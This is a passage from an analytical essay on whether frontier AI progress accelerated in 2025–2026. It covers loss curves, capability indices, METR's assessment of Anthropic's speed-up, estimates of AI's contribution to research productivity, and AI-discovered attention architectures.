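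In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) explains such cases by noting that developers measure pretraining loss before reinforcement learning begins, so it cannot reflect the effects of that stage. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it alone as a limit on development. Larsen and colleagues add that developers could game such a limit. They say one could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would give zero probability to any word containing that letter, so its log-perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite.

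*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) proposes a simpler explanation for the steep fall in OpenAI's series. It suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem in early 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once, so the fall is mostly catching up. The long-run average makes this somewhat plausible. Since GPT-3.5, log-perplexity has fallen by an average of roughly 0.04 to 0.05 a year, about twice the slope before 2026 and less than a third of the slope since.

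Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on December 4, fits this account fairly well. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, but the change was less clear, partly because the loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different test data, so their figures aren't directly comparable. If OpenAI was mainly catching up, its curve should flatten once the backlog is used up, but nine months of data are too few to check that.

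### What the scales can and cannot show

An index's units can make progress appear to accelerate, or hide acceleration. Suppose that three models, released a year apart, score 130, 140 and 150, and that each ten-point gain multiplies the odds of passing a test by five. The table shows each model's chances of passing an easy test and a hard one.

| Model's score | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
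| 130 | 50% | 4% |
| 140 | 83% | 17% |
| 150 | 96% | 50% |

For the same three models, progress is steady on the index, slows on the easy test and speeds up on the hard one. The index has the advantage of not stopping at 100%, but its equal steps depend on the formula Epoch AI chose. Someone could replace θ with another quantity that rises whenever θ rises and adjust the formula to match. The predicted benchmark scores would be exactly the same, but the straight line since 2024 might become a curve.

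Hours are less arbitrary, but the same proportional increase in hours does not always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

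This probably strengthens the case for acceleration since 2025. By Metavert's figures, the best models' horizons grew from about 4 minutes in early 2024 to between 15 and 30 minutes by the end of that year, a range in which gains are easier. The measured doubling time has become shorter since then, even though gains at longer horizons are harder. The same correction makes the progress of 2024 look less impressive.

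The right scale again depends on the question. Hours are the natural unit for predicting when models will complete month-long projects. Effective compute would be better for judging whether training methods are improving faster, but outsiders do not have the figures for closed models.

The three measures that accelerated also overlap, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than three independent results would be. The ECI and the mathematics index both draw on Epoch AI's benchmark data, and all three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Answers in both subjects are easy to check, which suits reinforcement learning, and developers have deliberately tried to improve the results. The loss series is more independent, but its trend breaks in 2026, not 2024, so it does not confirm the same acceleration.

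The ECI and METR's capability index also set no limit on how much a model can write before answering. If developers use more computation for each answer, scores can rise without any change in what the model learned. Users do get better answers this way, but adding computation can become too expensive, so a trend that depends on it may not continue at the same rate.

METR's November update included some tasks without clear answers. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models judged philosophical arguments less well than people did. These results show that models are weaker at such work, but not that they are improving at it more slowly. To measure the pace, researchers would need comparable scores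 on the same tasks for models from several years. For now, the evidence of acceleration covers mainly work that a computer can check, and there is no comparable evidence for other work.

### The slowdown of late 2024

In November 2024, several news organizations reported that leading companies were getting disappointing results from larger models. The Information wrote that OpenAI's next model, Orion, improved less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. Sutskever told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had leveled off. Many people concluded that AI progress as a whole was slowing.

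Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave a more careful account with Benedikt Ströbl that December in *Is AI progress slowing down?* They thought it was too early to declare the end of scaling, and noted that industry insiders had changed their story very quickly. They expected quick gains from letting models compute for longer before answering, but mainly in areas such as mathematics and programming. They also argued that better test scores would not translate directly into economic effects, because companies and users need time to build and adopt products.

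OpenAI's log-perplexity series now gives some support to the original reports. Mowshowitz points out that, except for the larger GPT-4.5, it shows little difference between models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, a span of almost three years. Raschka takes the series as confirmation that pretraining never reached a plateau, but for OpenAI this fits 2026 much better than 2024 and 2025. Not every lab had this trouble, since Anthropic's loss kept falling.

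The people who announced a slowdown in progress as a whole were wrong. They were looking at one source of progress just as developers were moving to another. Orion became GPT-4.5, which scored 138 on the ECI in February 2025, slightly above the trend for non-reasoning models. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, released two months earlier, had already scored 143. The best score reached 150 in August 2025 and 162 in June 2026.

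Forecasts of a sudden leap also did badly. Greenblatt had thought that developers' great expansion of reinforcement learning might bring models to an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but it did not. Greenblatt concluded that progress in 2025 was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps.

Frequent releases may have made this acceleration hard to notice. GPT-4 held the highest ECI score for about a year, and Epoch AI found that no later model had led for much more than three months. The best score barely moved in that year, from 126.2 for GPT-4 to 126.5 for Claude 3 Opus. Progress then came in smaller, more frequent steps, so each new model seemed like a minor improvement on one from a few weeks before.

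How large an advance GPT-5 appears to be depends on which model it is compared with. Epoch AI compared it with GPT-4 instead of the models released just before it, and found dramatic benchmark gains, as there had been between GPT-3 and GPT-4. That comparison counters the claim that GPT-5 was a small advance, but it cannot show whether progress sped up, because Epoch AI used different benchmarks for the two pairs of models.

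Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation of uneven gains has held up better than the two bolder forecasts. The clearest accelerations came in mathematics and programming, and there was none on WeirdML. In November 2026, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that it was unsurprising that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks. But the gains in checkable work went further than his and Narayanan's account suggested, and by 2026 OpenAI's models were solving open problems in mathematics.

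## What caused the speed-up of 2026 and whether it can last

Benchmark scores can show that models began to improve faster, but they reveal little about why, so METR went to Anthropic to investigate. A team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked there from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR worked only from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

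### The measurement behind "twice as fast"

METR used Anthropic's internal version of the ECI to compare how fast the company's models improved in two periods. Their scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Mowshowitz notes that an earlier estimate, from one of Anthropic's model reports, was about 1.7. He adds that the released models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview followed by a return to the old pace. Including newer, unreleased models raises the estimate and makes a lasting change of pace more plausible.

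The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score. METR also had to choose which models to include and assume how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. Under other assumptions, the ratio ranges from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9. According to Brinsa, most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

When the data include models from all developers, the ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the change. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case 1.4 is probably too low. Anthropic had also made relatively slow progress before late 2025, so part of the increase could be a return to a normal pace.

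Most of the METR team estimated the speed-up at "around twice," partly because of evidence they could not publish. They would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's best scores on the public ECI give a similar ratio, about 1.7.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. It is confident that training compute did not start growing faster.

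### How far readers can rely on it

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and METR writes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions listed in Bot Mutiny include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. An outsider would need this information to tell whether the speed-up came from a better architecture, better data, or faster researchers.

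Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers speed up. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) describes compute and training information as commercially sensitive and presents outside evaluators as the alternative to publishing it. That arrangement depends on readers trusting the evaluators. METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

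METR may not have been looking for a dramatic result. Mowshowitz reports that its team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research.

Some public evidence supports the claim that Anthropic sped up, but much less supports the 80% figure. Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled whether that figure is right, because METR found that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

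### Anthropic's estimate in August

Three months earlier, in its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic had estimated that the gain from AI assistance was large, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident in this judgment than before, because its most concrete tests were no longer capturing improvements in the models.

The private version was less definite than the public one. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

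The difference matters because Anthropic treats a doubling caused by AI as a warning sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its models were low as of July 15, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR (2026) had also objected to Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, concluding that the evidence did not establish that the risk was very low, although METR accepted that conclusion on other grounds. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey in which it counted a missing answer as a negative one, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. In April, Anthropic still described the acceleration as "well short of" a doubling. By August it thought a doubling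 was plausible, so either the change was very fast or the earlier estimates were too low.

### Looking for the cause in public data

Each possible cause should produce some evidence that can be observed outside the company. The table lists compute for final training runs separately from compute for experiments because METR's finding on compute growth concerns training.

| Possible cause | What outsiders should see | What they have seen |
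|---|---|---|
| AI labor | More code and experiments per researcher, and faster progress after each better internal model | Much more code per person in 2026 |
| Training compute | Final training runs growing faster than before | METR found no faster growth at Anthropic |
| Experiment compute | Spending on chips growing faster than final training runs | Fast-growing revenue, but no public breakdown of compute |
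| Data | The largest gains in subjects where developers bought or generated data | Uneven gains, which reinforcement learning also explains |
| Reinforcement learning | Large gains on checkable tasks and little change in pretraining loss | A good fit for 2024 and 2025 |
| New architecture | A break in pretraining loss, or a competitor publishing a similar design | A break in OpenAI's loss in 2026 and a less clear one in Anthropic's |

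Reinforcement learning is the best-supported explanation for the earlier acceleration, though Epoch AI notes that its effect is hard to separate from that of the extra compute per answer that came with it. METR's finding on compute does not rule out reinforcement learning as a cause in 2026, because a developer could move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning while the total kept growing at its old rate. METR saw figures for both stages, so it may have checked for such a shift.

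Such a shift can speed up progress only for a while. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the pace it measures will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes a sizable share of compute. Suppose total training compute grows fourfold a year, and the share for reinforcement learning rises from 1% to 10% in the first year and to 50% in the second, then stays there. Compute for reinforcement learning grows 40-fold in the first year, 20-fold in the second, and fourfold a year after that. Anthropic's pace in 2026 does not yet show the predicted slowdown, but the predicted period runs through 2027.

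The break in pretraining loss is the most interesting clue to a possible hidden architecture, because reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and cannot explain the break. But better data or a better optimizer could also have caused it. OpenAI's Astra shows that a leading company can change its architecture and disclose little about it. METR may know whether Anthropic did something similar, but the published assessment doesn't rule it out.

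These causes also overlap. If an AI agent helps find a better architecture, the agent and the architecture both contribute to the gain. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up.

The timing suggests that AI labor did not start the acceleration. METR researcher Kwa (2026) cites Anthropic figures for code per contributor, which was 2.5 times its 2021–2024 level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. METR dates the faster pace from October 2025, before most of that increase. If AI now causes 80% of the acceleration, then either the other causes have faded or the pace has risen further during the year, and we can't tell which from an average for the whole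 period.

### From more code to faster research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures quantity and not quality. Kwa tried to work out how much more research such an increase would imply. Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time on code before AI, and that their total output depends on code output n and other output o:

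output = n^0.5 × o^0.5

If n rises eightfold and o stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

This formula assumes that code can partly replace other work. If every project needed the two in fixed proportion, code output could not have risen eightfold. Even if coding took no time, researchers would have only twice as much time for everything else, so they could complete at most twice as many projects. At the other extreme, if code replaced other work easily, researchers would have moved most of their time into coding, and eightfold output would mean that each hour of coding had become only about 4 or 5 times as productive. Across a wide range of assumptions between these extremes, the answer stays between 2.75 and 2.91.

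The quality of the code is a more serious problem. In a 2025 trial by METR, developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, the real increase in code is 4.4-fold and the gain in research output is about twofold. Researchers may also be producing programs that add little and that they would not have written by hand. Kwa's central estimate is a gain of about 2.5-fold from coding help alone, but other METR staff disagree with it.

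Surveys give a wide range of figures. METR (2026) asked technical workers how AI had changed the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. The median for speed was 3 times, but people can save a lot of time on tasks that matter little. Anthropic's staff gave a median of 4 times in March 2026. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that this should mean the company would be equally happy to lose all AI assistance if its technical staff could do four hours' work in every hour. The essay considers this very unlikely. By October, informal emoji polls of Anthropic's staff put the speed-up from the company's best internal model at 12 times.

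People can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. In the 2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. That result is now old, and the trial has become hard to repeat. In the follow-up by METR (2026), 30% to 50% of developers held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The follow-up therefore missed tasks on which AI probably helps most, and METR regards its new estimate as a likely lower bound on the speed-up.

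Kwa then converts research output into the pace of research, using Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 for labor:

2.83^0.55 ≈ 1.77

A 1.77-fold speed-up in research is less than METR's assessment seems to require. Suppose, as in the simplest case of Cotra's argument, that growth in training compute supplied half of Anthropic's earlier progress and research the other half. If only the research half speeds up, to 1.77 times its old rate, total progress rises to (1 + 1.77) / 2, or about 1.4 times its old rate. If AI contributed 80% of a doubling, it would raise the total to about 1.8 times. Research would have to go 2.6 times as fast to produce that increase, which takes about 5.7 times the labor if compute for experiments is fixed.

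The two estimates do not contradict each other, because Kwa used code from the spring and METR's judgment is for October. Kwa's formula gives a factor of 5.7 if code output had risen to 16 times its old level and AI had doubled researchers' output in everything else they do. That is possible, since models improved over the summer, but Anthropic has not published the figures. If output did not rise that much, extra compute for experiments probably caused part of the speed-up, or the 80% figure is too high.

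### Architectures that AI has found

Writing code faster may only produce more small improvements. Several teams have tested whether AI can find new architectures by letting it search for them.

The best-known attempt to automate architecture research is ASI-Arch, a system that proposes a change to a network, runs the experiment, analyzes the result and uses it to choose the next change. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, first released as "AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery". They applied it to linear attention, and after 1,773 experiments it had found 105 designs that they class as state of the art. The best one improved on DeltaNet, the starting point, by nearly three times as much as the human-designed Mamba2 did.

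That ratio makes the gain sound larger than it is. *ASI-Evolve* (2026), which describes a later system and reports a similar ratio, puts Mamba2's advantage over DeltaNet at 0.34 points, so a gain three times as large is about one point on a set of benchmarks. The original title also overstated the result, because AlphaGo beat the best human players at the full game, whereas ASI-Arch improved one family of designs.

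A search this large can also select designs that were just lucky. If 1,773 equally good designs had scores that varied randomly with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the highest score would probably be about 1 point above the average. Researchers can correct for this by training the winners again from a new random start, preferably at a larger size.

The strongest result of 2026 was also checked at a larger size. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that evaluated only 63 candidate designs. The best, Context-First DeltaNet, builds on GDN2, a relative of the Gated DeltaNet layers in some Qwen models. GDN2 keeps its memory in a matrix. The new design adds a second memory, a vector that is also updated with each token, and the network uses both to predict a key's value.

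| Measure, at 150 million weights | GDN2 | Context-First DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 12.21 | 11.90 |
| Common-sense questions | 44.48% | 44.63% |
| Retrieving facts from a text | 28.91% | 50.00% |

The perplexity gain is a fall of 0.026 in log-perplexity, and the gain on common-sense questions is negligible. The gain in retrieval is large, though, and exact lookup is the known weakness of fixed-size memories. The agents chose the design partly for its scores on these measures, so some of the gain could be luck. The researchers then trained the design and the baselines, including Kimi K3's KDA layers, at about 1.3 billion weights and found that the design remained effective.

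Context-First DeltaNet has few new parts, because the LSTM already carried a vector from token to token and matrix memories go back to the fast weights of 1991. It is probably a new combination of parts. Its retrieval score is a real improvement, but hybrids already solve the same problem by keeping some full attention. It is too recent to have had much influence. Like SwiGLU and KDA, it is a useful replacement for one piece of a network.

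Most of the transformer would also fail the parts test, so failing it counts little against a design. The more important difference is that the transformer's inventors removed something most researchers took for granted, while these searches start with linear attention and look for better versions of it. *ASI-Evolve* gave its system about 150 notes from 100 papers on linear attention and related designs, which saves the system from repeating old work but probably also keeps it close to that work.

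AI has made larger measured gains in speeding up existing code. In an internal test reported by Tom's Hardware, Anthropic asks each new model to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Engineers have presumably already optimized the code Anthropic uses to train its models, so this result does not mean that it trains them 52 times as fast.

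METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life." If AI causes most of Anthropic's acceleration, it does so mainly by helping people do the work.

### A jump, a faster pace or a rising pace

A speed-up can continue in different ways. Suppose that a company's models gain 12 index points in one year and 24 in the next.

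| Year | Gain after a one-time jump | Gain at a lasting faster pace | Gain at a rising pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 3 | 12 | 24 | 36 |

The three cases are identical until the third year, and Anthropic has only just finished its second year. The unreleased models are some evidence against a one-time jump, because the faster trend continued after Mythos Preview, but they are not yet enough to tell the other two cases apart.

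Some of the possible causes would be temporary. Reinforcement learning's share of compute can grow only so far, and a company can catch up with its competitors only once. AI labor could raise the pace for longer, but if ideas become harder to find, it can do so only while researchers' productivity keeps growing.

The evidence on that growth is mixed. Anthropic's code per contributor rose 2.3-fold between the last quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026, but only 1.4-fold in the following quarter. Kwa notes that the last figure may cover only about half of that quarter, so it could be too low. Respondents to METR's survey estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected 2.5 by March 2027, a rise of 54% in the first year and an expected 25% in the second. Anthropic's staff estimates, by contrast, tripled from 4 to 12 in seven months,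 although an emoji poll is not closely comparable with the earlier survey.

More compute for experiments can also sustain the pace. Kwa estimates that compute grows threefold a year, which at a weight of 0.45 raises the effective input to research 1.6-fold a year, even if labor does not change. In Kwa's example, compute grows eightfold in two years while researchers become 3.5 times as productive. Research would then go about 5 times as fast but only just reach Anthropic's warning threshold, which counts only the part of the speed-up caused by AI labor, in this case a doubling.

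AI companies' revenue helps pay for that compute, and its growth has sped up. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Much of the speed-up came from Anthropic's growing share of the total. Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so the combined growth rate could rise without either company growing faster than before. Todd leaves open whether Anthropic can keep growing tenfold a year once it earns most of the revenue.
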